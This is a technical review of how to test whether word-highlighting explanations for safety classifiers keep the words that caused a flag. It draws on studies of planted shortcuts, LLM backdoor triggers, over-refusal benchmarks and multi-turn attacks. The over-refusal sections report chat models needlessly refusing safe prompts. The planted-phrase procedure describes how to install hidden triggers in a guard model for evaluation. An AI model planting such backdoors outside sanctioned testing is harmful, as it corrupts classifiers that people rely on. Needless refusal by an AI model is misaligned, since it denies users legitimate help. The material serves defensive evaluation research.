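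A small change of wording can affect how well an explanation does in these tests. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Across four BERT-based models and GPT-2, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of common attribution methods could differ significantly between the two versions. The swapped words also affected the correct label in these pairs. Still, a display that passes for one message may fail for a near copy, so each flag needs its own test.

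Another way to answer the objection is to retrain the model so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR, a method from Hooker and colleagues, removes the features scored as important from the data and trains a new model on what is left. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text by masking tokens in stages and retraining. If the scores are faithful, the new model should do worse than one trained on text with random tokens masked. They tested four kinds of score on eight datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

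ROAR can help an operator choose an attribution method, but it can't test the explanation for a single flag because it evaluates a large set of explanations together. It also uses newly trained models. A classifier trained on messages without the word "poison" might learn to rely more on requests for other people's accounts, so its behaviour would be poor evidence of what the original classifier relied on.

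A compromise is to train the classifier once on incomplete text, before any flag needs explaining. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. This reduced accuracy on complete text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

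The training also changed the test results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best word sets found by random search had an average comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for the specially trained ones. This suggests that part of the 0.56 came from the ordinary models' reaction to strange input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses similar training and checks at every step that the masked text still resembles the model's training data. The drawback is that an operator has to use the specially trained classifier to flag content, because otherwise the test describes a classifier that didn't make the flag.

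### Soft perturbation

Some researchers avoid hard cuts by removing tokens at random, a method called soft perturbation. To test sufficiency, they keep each token with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding in about nine samples out of ten and becomes a zero vector in the other. To test comprehensiveness, they keep each token with a probability of one minus its score.

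The version in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* uses the Hellinger distance to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. D is the distance after a soft perturbation, and D₀ is the distance when every input embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is (D₀ − D)/D₀, or zero if that is negative, and here larger is better. Soft comprehensiveness is D/D₀, where D is measured after a perturbation that is more likely to remove important tokens.

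The paper mainly argues that a method can do well on these measures just by giving high scores. The expected number of kept tokens is the sum of the scores, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb film reviews with the LLM Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while IG kept 18 and gradient times input kept 19. As a result, random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than the 0.089 for IG and 0.086 for gradient times input.

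The remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target π. If three tokens score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of kept tokens is their sum, 1.5. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected number to 1.07 without changing the tokens' order. Choosing α separately for each method makes all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. The paper repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each value, and takes the area under the resulting curve. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the smaller LLMs tested.

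Soft perturbation is little use for checking a finished display. If kept tokens score 1 and all others score 0, raising the scores to a power changes nothing, and the soft test becomes an ordinary deletion test. With uncut scores, it measures the quality of the attribution method but can't detect whether the cut removed a trigger. It also replaces embeddings with zeros, one of the more disruptive methods in Hase and colleagues' encoder experiments. The paper acknowledges that its altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

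### Results for gradient methods on LLMs

Three papers from 2026 apply such tests to decoder LLMs, which generate text one token at a time and are the basis of most guard models. None of the papers tests a safety classifier. Two report results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes hard deletion tests alongside the soft ones. The deletion test removes tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's answer changes. The insertion test adds tokens back in the same order and records how often the answer still differs from the original. A good method scores high on deletion and low on insertion.

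*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) replaced embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. Its "disruption" score reflects that probability after the top tokens are removed, and its "recovery" score reflects the probability when only the top tokens are kept. The total is recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. Known 1000 is a set of factual sentences to complete, and SQuAD is a set of questions about passages.

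| Test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Random | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, IMDb (higher is better) | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| Deletion, SST-2 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.306 | 0.282 |
| Deletion, BoolQ | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Insertion, IMDb (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Insertion, SST-2 | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.217 |
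| Insertion, BoolQ | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Recovery minus disruption, Known 1000 (higher is better) | 8.6 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| Recovery minus disruption, SQuAD | 1.8 | −3.3 | 29.2 | 61.6 |
| Recovery minus disruption, IMDb | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.1 |

All three gradient methods beat random order on every insertion test. On the deletion tests for film reviews, IG and the plain gradient did slightly worse than random order, and gradient times input did only slightly better. So the methods found words that were enough to produce the answer, but removing those words didn't reliably change it, probably because the rest of the review contained similar evidence. In a safety classifier, the same pattern would mean that the classifier flags the kept words on their own and also flags the text left after removing them.

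A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave similar results in the soft tests. Averaged over five datasets, IG beat random scores on sufficiency (0.601 to 0.510) but was slightly worse on comprehensiveness (0.366 to 0.377). On SST-2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the words. That is discouraging for displays that keep only 5% or 10% of the words, although the hard insertion results are better.

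The figures from Jantsch and colleagues suggest that IG's advantage over random depends largely on how concentrated the evidence is. IG did far better than random on SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on one part of the passage, but only slightly better on IMDb, where the evidence is spread over the whole review. Its advantage is probably also larger for flags caused by one short request than for flags caused by the general tone of a long text. The plain gradient was no better than random on either dataset, which is a good reason not to use it by itself.

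Each of these papers introduces its own attribution method and finds that it does well. Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), works backwards from the output through a simplified version of the network. It scored 28.1 on Known 1000, 74.8 on SQuAD and 30.2 on IMDb. Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with a more exact test that swaps internal activations between inputs, and the two sets of scores for 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80. That supports LTP's scores for parts of the network, but it doesn't show whether zeroing words in the input is a fair test.

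Grad-ELLM, the method in the paper on controlled retained information, combines gradients with attention and had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both smaller models. However, the number of layers it included was tuned for the best performance on each dataset and model, while the other methods mostly ran at default settings. IG used only 16 steps, which may be too few, so the table may understate how well it can do.

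Shilpika and colleagues tested six models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They compared their score with gradient times input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, LIME and other methods on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two further measures. In most cases, their score did better than the others or came close. They used only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking. They also note that running the same prompt repeatedly on a graphics card can change the log-probabilities slightly. When testing a flag, scoring the full text several times shows how large this variation is, and differences no larger than that can be ignored.

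Measuring each token's effect directly may be worth the extra computing time for important flags. Value Zeroing, which blanks each token's internal representation in turn, had the best average deletion score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 0.286, compared with 0.265 for gradient times input and 0.231 for random order. It took about 45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.6 seconds for gradient times input and 6.5 for IG.

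Another option is to search for a better set of words. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 passes through a BERT model. On SNLI, IG had an average comprehensiveness of 0.34, whereas trying random sets of words and keeping the best reached 0.87. The search had an advantage because it optimised the same measure used to score it, and it may have found odd fragments that happened to disturb the model. Still, the gap shows that IG missed sets of words with a much larger effect. To explain a flag, an operator could search for a small set of words whose deletion prevents it, then confirm the result with a neutral rewording.

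### Comparing words with phrases

Deleting more words usually lowers a score further, so comprehensiveness tends to be higher for longer displays. This matters when a tool can show either single words or whole phrases. In the garden message, deleting the seven-word phrase lowers the score by 0.498, and deleting "poison" lowers it by 0.154. The larger drop doesn't show that the phrase is the better explanation, because that deletion removes seven words rather than one.

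In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) corrected for differences in explanation length when comparing single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Pairs can show connections that single tokens can't. In an example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, highlighting "Rodney" in a claim does not show that the model matched it with the same name in the evidence. But the top pair of phrases contains more tokens than the top single token, so for each text Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the top k pairs of phrases and allowed the other kinds of explanation the same number.

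Sun and colleagues tested two small language models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with three ways of computing scores, for a total of 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons, and pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in seven. Sun and colleagues attribute the better sufficiency to phrases preserving more of the meaning. Phrases also include words that contribute little to the prediction, which would explain their lower comprehensiveness. The paper measures sufficiency as the share of predictions that stay the same, so higher is better, whereas lower is better under ERASER's definition.

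When each display of the garden message has seven words, the list of single words scores better than the phrase on both measures. The list, which contains "poison" and six words from the phrase, has a comprehensiveness of 0.635 and a sufficiency of 0.043, compared with 0.498 and 0.154 for the phrase. The same is true of any additive classifier with exact scores, because deleting the k highest-scoring words always removes the most evidence that k words can. Phrases can do better when the scores are noisy or when the classifier responds to words in combination. They may also be easier to read, which neither measure captures. Deleting either set of seven words leaves a message that the classifier does not flag, and a reviewer might reasonably prefer the complete request to a list that omits one of its words.

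## Testing the method on triggers known in advance

A deletion test compares two runs of the classifier, so it doesn't provide a correct answer to check a display against. If the classifier still flags a text without the tokens the display kept, the display may have omitted the trigger, or the gaps may have caused a new flag. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input and that the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Most guard models were presumably not trained on texts with missing words.

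A researcher can test the display against a known trigger by planting one. The researcher trains a classifier on data in which a chosen phrase always comes with the label "unsafe", confirms that the classifier relies on the phrase, and then checks whether the display contains it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a planted cue provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, and that words marked by people can't provide this alone.

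### Planted shortcuts in BERT and LSTM classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a full procedure for such tests. They used two kinds of classifier that were common at the time: BERT, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They planted three types of shortcut:

- Single token: the invented token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
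- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

None of these tokens occurred in the original data. Bastings and colleagues copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label according to the rule. The copies made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

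They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on test sets in which every text contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, or chance, on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

Two measures compare the scores with the planted tokens. Precision@k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the trigger. It shows how much of the trigger a display of the top k tokens would keep. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. It shows roughly how long a display would have to be to include the whole trigger.

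Toxicity is the closest of the three datasets to a safety classifier's work. It contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, and a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic. The other two contain film reviews, whose labels depend on their overall tone. The table gives precision on Toxicity, with mean rank in parentheses. The IG scores explain the logit and use 100 steps.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
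|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) | 1.00 (1) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| IG, baseline of mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (LSTM) | 0.69 (4) | 0.50 (63) | 0.47 (40) | 1.00 (1) | 0.71 (29) | 0.78 (20) |
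| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| Random order | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.03 (27) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |

On BERT, the gradient norm found almost every planted token, whereas gradient times input ranked the single planted token first in only 41% of texts. On the LSTM, gradient times input did better than the gradient norm. The best method for one classifier can therefore be among the worst for another, even on the same data with the same trigger.

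A method that finds one-token triggers also may not find two-token triggers. On BERT, LIME found every single-token trigger, but its precision fell to 0.59 when the label depended on two tokens, and a reviewer would have to read 77 tokens down its ranking on average to find both. The reviewer would typically see one token of the trigger, with the other far down the list.

A planted token can also end up near the bottom of a signed ranking. In an example from a BERT sentiment classifier, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and IG put it in the middle. A tool that sets negative scores to zero would drop such a token no matter how many tokens it displays.

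Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer, make its gradients less noisy. They don't explain why gradient times input fails on BERT, but a likely reason is that BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size early on. Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking an embedding, and the rescaling means that shrinking barely changes the output. This would also explain why IG with a baseline of zeros gave the same results as gradient times input, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. LLMs such as Llama pass on an unrescaled copy of each embedding alongside the rescaled one, so the failure may be milder there.

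The test favours the gradient norm in one respect, because every planted token supports the predicted label and so the norm's lack of a sign does not hurt its results here. Averaging the components of the gradient vector, instead of taking its length, cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 for single tokens.

Other settings also had large effects. With mask tokens as the baseline, IG on BERT found 69% of the single tokens when explaining the logit but 27% when explaining the probability. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed either figure by only one percentage point. For LIME, precision on ordered pairs was 0.78 when words were replaced with the unknown-word token and 0.58 when they were deleted. The unknown-word token had appeared in the classifier's training, which fits the requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

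These figures come from one training run per model, and both models are far smaller than current guard models. The results are good evidence that an attribution method needs testing on the classifier it will explain, but they aren't enough to determine which method suits a guard model.

### Later tests on LLMs

No published study appears to have repeated this procedure on a guard model, but two papers have tested gradient scores on triggers planted in LLMs that do other tasks.

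Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, to label film reviews by answering "A" for negative or "B" for positive. As with a guard model, the verdict depends on the difference between two logits. The planted triggers were two actors' names, one appearing only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the negative reviews' actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, GPT-2 mislabelled every review in which the name contradicted the review's sentiment.

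They then compared the scores of the planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. IG separated the two less well than both LIME and the paper's own method, which finds the attention components that push hardest towards a label and traces their output back to the input tokens. That method needs one forward pass, while LIME needs 3,000. Eshuijs and colleagues used absolute scores and didn't apply a cut, so their results concern only the scores.

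In their experiment, GPT-2 still labelled 54% of the positive reviews correctly with the "bad" name inserted, so the name did not decide the label in those reviews. A test that counted every text containing the name would penalize the attribution method for ranking it low where it hardly affected the label.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, tested something closer to a finished display. They studied backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker hides in a model through its training data. Their LLMs, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a phrase such as "Current year: 2026". To find the phrase, they scored each prompt token by the norm of the gradient of the whole unsafe answer's log-probability with respect to that token. They then split the scores into a high and a low group with k-means, which looks for the two groups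 with the least internal variation, and kept the high group.

For models fine-tuned on film reviews, this kept 91% to 97% of the trigger tokens, depending on the attack, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it kept belonged to the trigger. This is the best published result for a thresholded gradient score on an LLM's planted trigger. But the conditions were favourable, because half of the fine-tuning examples were used to install the backdoor and most of the attacks used one short phrase. Plain gradients did no better than random order in the film-review tests by Jantsch and colleagues, where the evidence was more spread out.

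The two-group cut can also fail on longer phrases. In the message about the aunt's poison garden, the best split puts "poison" and all seven words of the request in the high group, although k-means can settle on "poison" alone if it starts from a poor guess. If the request were 14 words long, with 0.175 on each word instead of 0.35, the best split would leave only "poison" in the high group and discard the request.

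### A planted-phrase experiment for guard models

Anyone who can fine-tune a guard model can adapt the procedure to measure how often a cut removes the trigger. The main change is to vary the length of the planted phrase, because a longer phrase's score can be split among more tokens.

1. Write several phrases each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, using ordinary words. "Three copper lanterns hung by the north gate" has eight tokens if the tokenizer splits none of the words.
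2. Insert the phrases into harmless texts, one per text, label these texts unsafe and add them to the guard's training data. Bastings and colleagues added 20%, but the results from GPT-2 suggest that 1% may be enough.
3. Add decoys, which are harmless texts that contain only part of a phrase and keep the label "safe".
4. Train the guard on this data several times with different random seeds. Train a control copy without the planted phrases.
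5. Run both on new harmless texts that contain the phrases. The planted guard should flag nearly all of them and the control nearly none. Then replace the phrase in each flagged text with a neutral one of the same length, and keep only the texts that are no longer flagged.
6. Score the tokens with each attribution method, apply each cutting rule, and record the share of planted tokens kept and the share of flags with no planted token kept.

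The control here should flag almost nothing, because these phrases all point to "unsafe". By contrast, the control classifiers of Bastings and colleagues scored 50% because their shortcuts pointed to both labels equally often. The replacement test in step 5 removes any text in which the phrase did not decide the verdict, which addresses the complication in the GPT-2 results.

The decoys come from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in a model's weights rather than by scoring an input. It trains the model on decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but don't change the model's behaviour, and it counts a success only if the top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. In the guard experiment, decoys also control what the model learns. Without them, a guard might learn to react to "copper lanterns" alone, and a display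 that kept only those two words would be correct even though it omitted six planted tokens. With enough decoys, the guard has to use the whole phrase. Running the experiment both with and without decoys makes sense because natural triggers probably include some that need the whole phrase and some that need only part of it.

The two figures in step 6 measure different failures. Suppose one rule keeps four of the eight planted tokens in every text, and another keeps all eight in half of the texts and none in the rest. Both rules keep 50% of the planted tokens, but the first gives every reviewer a clue, while the second shows half of the reviewers only irrelevant words.

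Bland texts would make the test too easy, because only the planted phrase would look like a reason for a flag. Half of the test texts should also contain an alarming word in a harmless use, such as "poison garden", that doesn't cause a flag in the control guard. A further variant plants a phrase that always makes the guard label a text safe. If a display based on the gradient norm presents that phrase as a reason for a flag, it misleads the reader because the norm drops the sign.

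### Results that would count against a cutting rule

A rule that keeps every token never loses the trigger, so rules should be compared at settings that keep the same average number of tokens. They should also be compared with random choices of that many tokens. For a text of 200 tokens and a display of ten, a random choice misses a one-token trigger 95% of the time but misses all of an eight-token trigger only 66% of the time. A rule that lost both triggers equally often would therefore beat chance by less on the longer one.

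The clearest evidence against a rule would be a loss rate that rises with phrase length while the uncut scores remain good. Suppose the planted phrase has the highest total score of any stretch of its length in 95% of the texts, whether it has one token or eight. If the half-of-maximum rule removes every planted token from 2% of the displays for one-token phrases and 30% of those for eight-token phrases, the rule is at fault. If a rule that sums scores over spans loses the phrase in only 3% of displays at both lengths, without lengthening the average display, there is little reason to keep using the half-of-maximum rule.

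If the trigger phrase's total attribution is near zero before sparsification, losing the phrase counts against the attribution method rather than the sparsification rule. A rule should be dropped, whatever its other merits, if it does no better than random choice on texts where the attribution scores were good before sparsification.

Rare losses may not appear in a small sample. If a rule keeps at least one planted token in each of 300 flags, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The operator should decide what loss rate is tolerable before seeing the results.

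Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted phrase always has the same wording and label, which makes it a cleaner cue than most natural triggers. A rule that loses the planted phrase will probably lose many natural phrases too, but a rule that keeps it may still fail on a request that users word in hundreds of ways. The experiment also tests a retrained copy of the guard, so it should be repeated after any major update to the original.

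### Words that people have marked

Testing on data in which people have already marked the important words requires no retraining. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced XSB, a set of 580 prompts for studying needless refusals by chat models. Of these, 340 are safe prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", and 240 are unsafe. LLMs wrote the prompts, people filtered and corrected them, and each prompt has marked "focus" words that might cause a refusal.

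Yuan and colleagues compared these words with the ones that three attribution methods highlighted for Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, IG had 0.76, and feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, had 0.71. The paper doesn't specify a cutting rule or exactly how matches were counted. If every token was counted, these figures would be unimpressive. The question about Christmas lights has nine words, so if "strangle" is the only focus word, a method that highlighted nothing would be right about eight of them, an accuracy of 0.89.

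The test concerns a chat model's refusals rather than a classifier's flags, and the focus words are the ones people expected to cause a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the 340 safe prompts, so the focus words caused no refusal in all but about 29 of them. An attribution's agreement with the focus words therefore measures its plausibility, unless someone also checks that the model relied on those words.

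A later experiment in the paper provides some indirect evidence that the model relies on the words SHAP identified. Reducing the model's attention to those words raised compliance on safe prompts from 91.6% to 96.0%, which removed about half of the refusals. Telling the model to ignore them raised compliance only to 93.0%. Rephrasing the prompt raised it to 98.7%, but rephrasing changes much more than those words. Yuan and colleagues didn't try the same interventions on randomly chosen words, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on targeting the words SHAP identified.

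*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* reuses highlighted words in new texts. It trained a small encoder to imitate each chat model's refusals and took the three tokens with the highest IG scores from each rejected prompt. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new harmless prompts around those tokens, and the study kept those that the encoder also rejected. A word that leads to rejection in many unrelated prompts is a more credible trigger. However, GPT-4o-mini also saw the original prompt, so the new prompts may have shared its phrasing. The encoder may also rely on different words than the chat model does.

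### Toxic-span data

Research on hate speech and toxic comments has produced more text with marked words. HateXplain is a set of social media posts in which annotators highlighted the words behind their judgments, and the task in a competition at the 2021 SemEval workshop was to find the toxic spans in English comments. For prompts given to guard models, the closest equivalent is the set of word labels that Islam and Surdeanu obtained from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, and kept only the words named in both answers, if both answers agreed with the prompt's true label. This filters out some careless answers, but agreement with these labels still measures only plausibility.

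Measured plausibility depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a word as highlighted. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) cuts IG scores at each text's median before comparing them with human highlights, so about half of the words in every post count as highlighted. A good result at that setting is little evidence that a display of five words would also match human highlights. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), attention weights matched HateXplain's human highlights best, with an F1 of 0.60, and IG came second, but the results varied with the dataset and the thresholding method.

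*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports correlations between such measures on HateXplain. AUPRC compares the ranking of words with the human highlights across every possible threshold, while IoU F1 compares only the words left after a single cut. The correlation between the two was only 0.01, so a good ranking by AUPRC did not predict a good display by IoU F1. AUPRC also had a correlation of −0.28 with a soft version of comprehensiveness, which does not support the idea that explanations closer to human highlights are more faithful.

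Training on human highlights doesn't remove the difference. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a classifier to pay attention to the words annotators highlighted. The classifier's comprehensiveness was 0.417, lower than that of LIME explanations for an earlier HateXplain model.

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct published comparison of two cuts, using Chinese text. It scored each character by multiplying its embedding by the gradient, component by component, and taking the length of the result. It then cut the same classifier's scores in two ways. One kept the top 15% of tokens, and the other scanned the text in both directions for sharp rises and falls in the scores and kept the continuous spans between them. The study compared the results with human marks on 2,533 toxic texts, counting a span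 as found if the overlap was more than half.

| Same RoBERTa classifier | Spans found (recall) | Correct spans (precision) | Character recall | Character precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15% of tokens | 42.4% | 68.4% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Continuous spans | 71.3% | 59.9% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Displaying more text usually raises recall but lowers precision. Here both rose at the character level, so keeping more text can't be the only reason for the improvement. The top-15% cut had apparently discarded many marked characters and kept unmarked ones elsewhere. Li and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in Chinese, where meaning often depends on several characters in a row, than in English. But the meaning of a harmful request made of ordinary English words also depends on several words together, so the same remedy may help there.

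They also tested, on a separate dataset, whether the classifier relied on the extracted spans. Masking the spans lowered its confidence that a text was toxic, and lowered it more after they trained the classifier to concentrate its gradients on toxic spans. With the classifier trained this way, masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised average confidence, from 0.887 to 0.902. So the spans mattered to the classifier, but this test doesn't show whether the top-15% cut would have done worse.

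An operator can use any of these datasets to test faithfulness by first running its own classifier on the texts. For each flagged text, the operator replaces the marked words with neutral ones and keeps the text only if the flag disappears. In the texts that remain, the marked words are a verified trigger, and the two measures from the planted-phrase experiment apply. The marked words may not be the only trigger, so a display that omits them needs a remainder test before anyone counts it as wrong.

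### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in a single phrase. XSTest includes unsafe counterparts to its harmless prompts for comparison. For some types of prompt in XSB, Yuan and colleagues made the unsafe version by changing as little as possible, for example by replacing "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" with "strangle a person".

If a classifier flags only the unsafe version, the changed phrase is a trigger by definition, because replacing it prevented the flag. No one has to judge which words are important. The test is whether the display for the unsafe version includes any of the changed words. If the classifier flags both versions or neither, the pair has no verified trigger and must be left out. This could exclude a large share of the pairs for classifiers that flag many of XSTest's harmless prompts, as the probes Wang and colleagues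 tested did.

The pair about strangling shows why this test can contradict human marks. Most people would highlight "strangle", but that word is in both versions, so it can't explain why the classifier flagged only one. A display that kept only "strangle" would match a reviewer's expectations but omit a verified trigger, "a person". "Strangle" may be a trigger too, since "hug a person" would presumably not be flagged, so the most informative display would show both.

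The attribution scores in this test should use the tool's normal baseline. If IG used the safe version as its baseline, every word shared by the two versions would score exactly zero, so the changed phrase would rank first even if the tool were poor at finding triggers in ordinary use.

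## Explaining flags on long conversations

Sparsifying token attributions is riskier on a long conversation than on a single message. Each word's score tends to shrink as the text grows, and a fixed number of highlights covers a smaller share of the text. A request that looks harmless may be unsafe only because of something the user wrote ten turns earlier.

### Smaller scores and more competition

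When a probe averages over tokens, each token's contribution to the score is divided by the number of tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the score of such a probe as (1/n) Σ w · x_j, where n is the number of tokens, x_j contains the activations at token j and w contains the probe's weights. A token for which w · x_j is 8 adds 0.08 to the score of a 100-token message but only 0.0008 to the score of a 10,000-token conversation. An absolute threshold of 0.05 would keep the token in the message but drop it from the conversation.

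Some classifiers dilute their evidence less. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which they had placed in long prompts full of code. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks, while a probe that uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed 3%. The second probe's flags depend mostly on one short stretch, so the scores there needn't shrink as the text gets longer.

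*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short unsafe samples surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text. As the length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe samples that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. In the six guards examined more closely, attention from the verdict position to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits narrowed. Replacing the Wikipedia text with copies of the unsafe passage reduced the loss to 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than from length itself.

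Dilution also complicates the test that runs the classifier on the kept words alone. When Chen and colleagues showed the six guards only the unsafe passage, the detection rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Kept words can therefore score higher alone than in the full conversation, so a flag on them alone is weaker evidence that they caused the original flag.

A fixed k is also more likely to miss a trigger word in a longer text, because more irrelevant tokens could outscore it. Ten tokens are 5% of a 200-token prompt but 0.1% of a 10,000-token conversation. If the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve, the tenth highest of 200 is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the tenth highest of 10,000 is about 3.1 above it. A trigger word that scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average would be in the top ten for the prompt but not for the conversation. Keeping the top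 5% of tokens avoids this, but it would mean displaying 500 tokens for the conversation.

There is little direct evidence that gradient scores get worse with length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, remarked that longer inputs made these scores worse in BERT-type sentiment classifiers, but their measurements only partly support this. The comprehensiveness of one version of IG was 0.223 on short film reviews and 0.111 on longer business reviews, but 0.214 on IMDb film reviews, which are also long.

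### Requests that are harmless by themselves

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three kinds of multi-turn attack against three chat models and measured how well a single direction in a model's activations separated harmful conversations from benign ones. The separation was clearest when the model had read the whole conversation and generally worse when it had read only the latest message. Part of the information about harm therefore came from earlier turns, at least in these chat models.

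For example, suppose a user writes early in a conversation, "My ex moved away and asked me never to contact her again." Five turns later the user asks, "How could I find out which gym someone goes to?" If the classifier's logit is 2 when both messages are present and −2 when either is missing, IG gives each message a total score of 2. If each message's total divides evenly among its words, each of the ten words in the question scores 0.20 and each of the twelve in the earlier message scores 0.17.

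A top-ten display would show the whole gym question and nothing else. Deleting the question prevents the flag, so the display passes the remainder test. But a reviewer would see a harmless question and probably conclude that the classifier had made a mistake. Running the kept words alone gives a logit of −2, which shows that something is missing from the display.

### Labelling evidence by replaying conversations

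*Beyond Unsafe Detection* is the most thorough study of this problem. It introduces MTAG-Bench, a set of 4,167 conversations, and MTAG-Probe, a model trained to find the user turns and words that led a chat model into unsafe replies. The core of the benchmark is 1,217 adversarial and 1,217 benign conversations, averaging nearly 18 turns each. Another 1,146 are used only to train detection of unsafe conversations, and 587 are difficult harmless conversations for stress tests.

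For about two-fifths of the adversarial conversations, one LLM played the attacker and wrote each message after seeing the chat model's last reply. For the rest, stronger LLMs wrote all the user's messages in advance. Each adversarial conversation has a benign counterpart. In the first group, the counterpart has the same scenario and opening but then heads towards a safe goal, so a classifier can't tell the two apart by alarming vocabulary alone.

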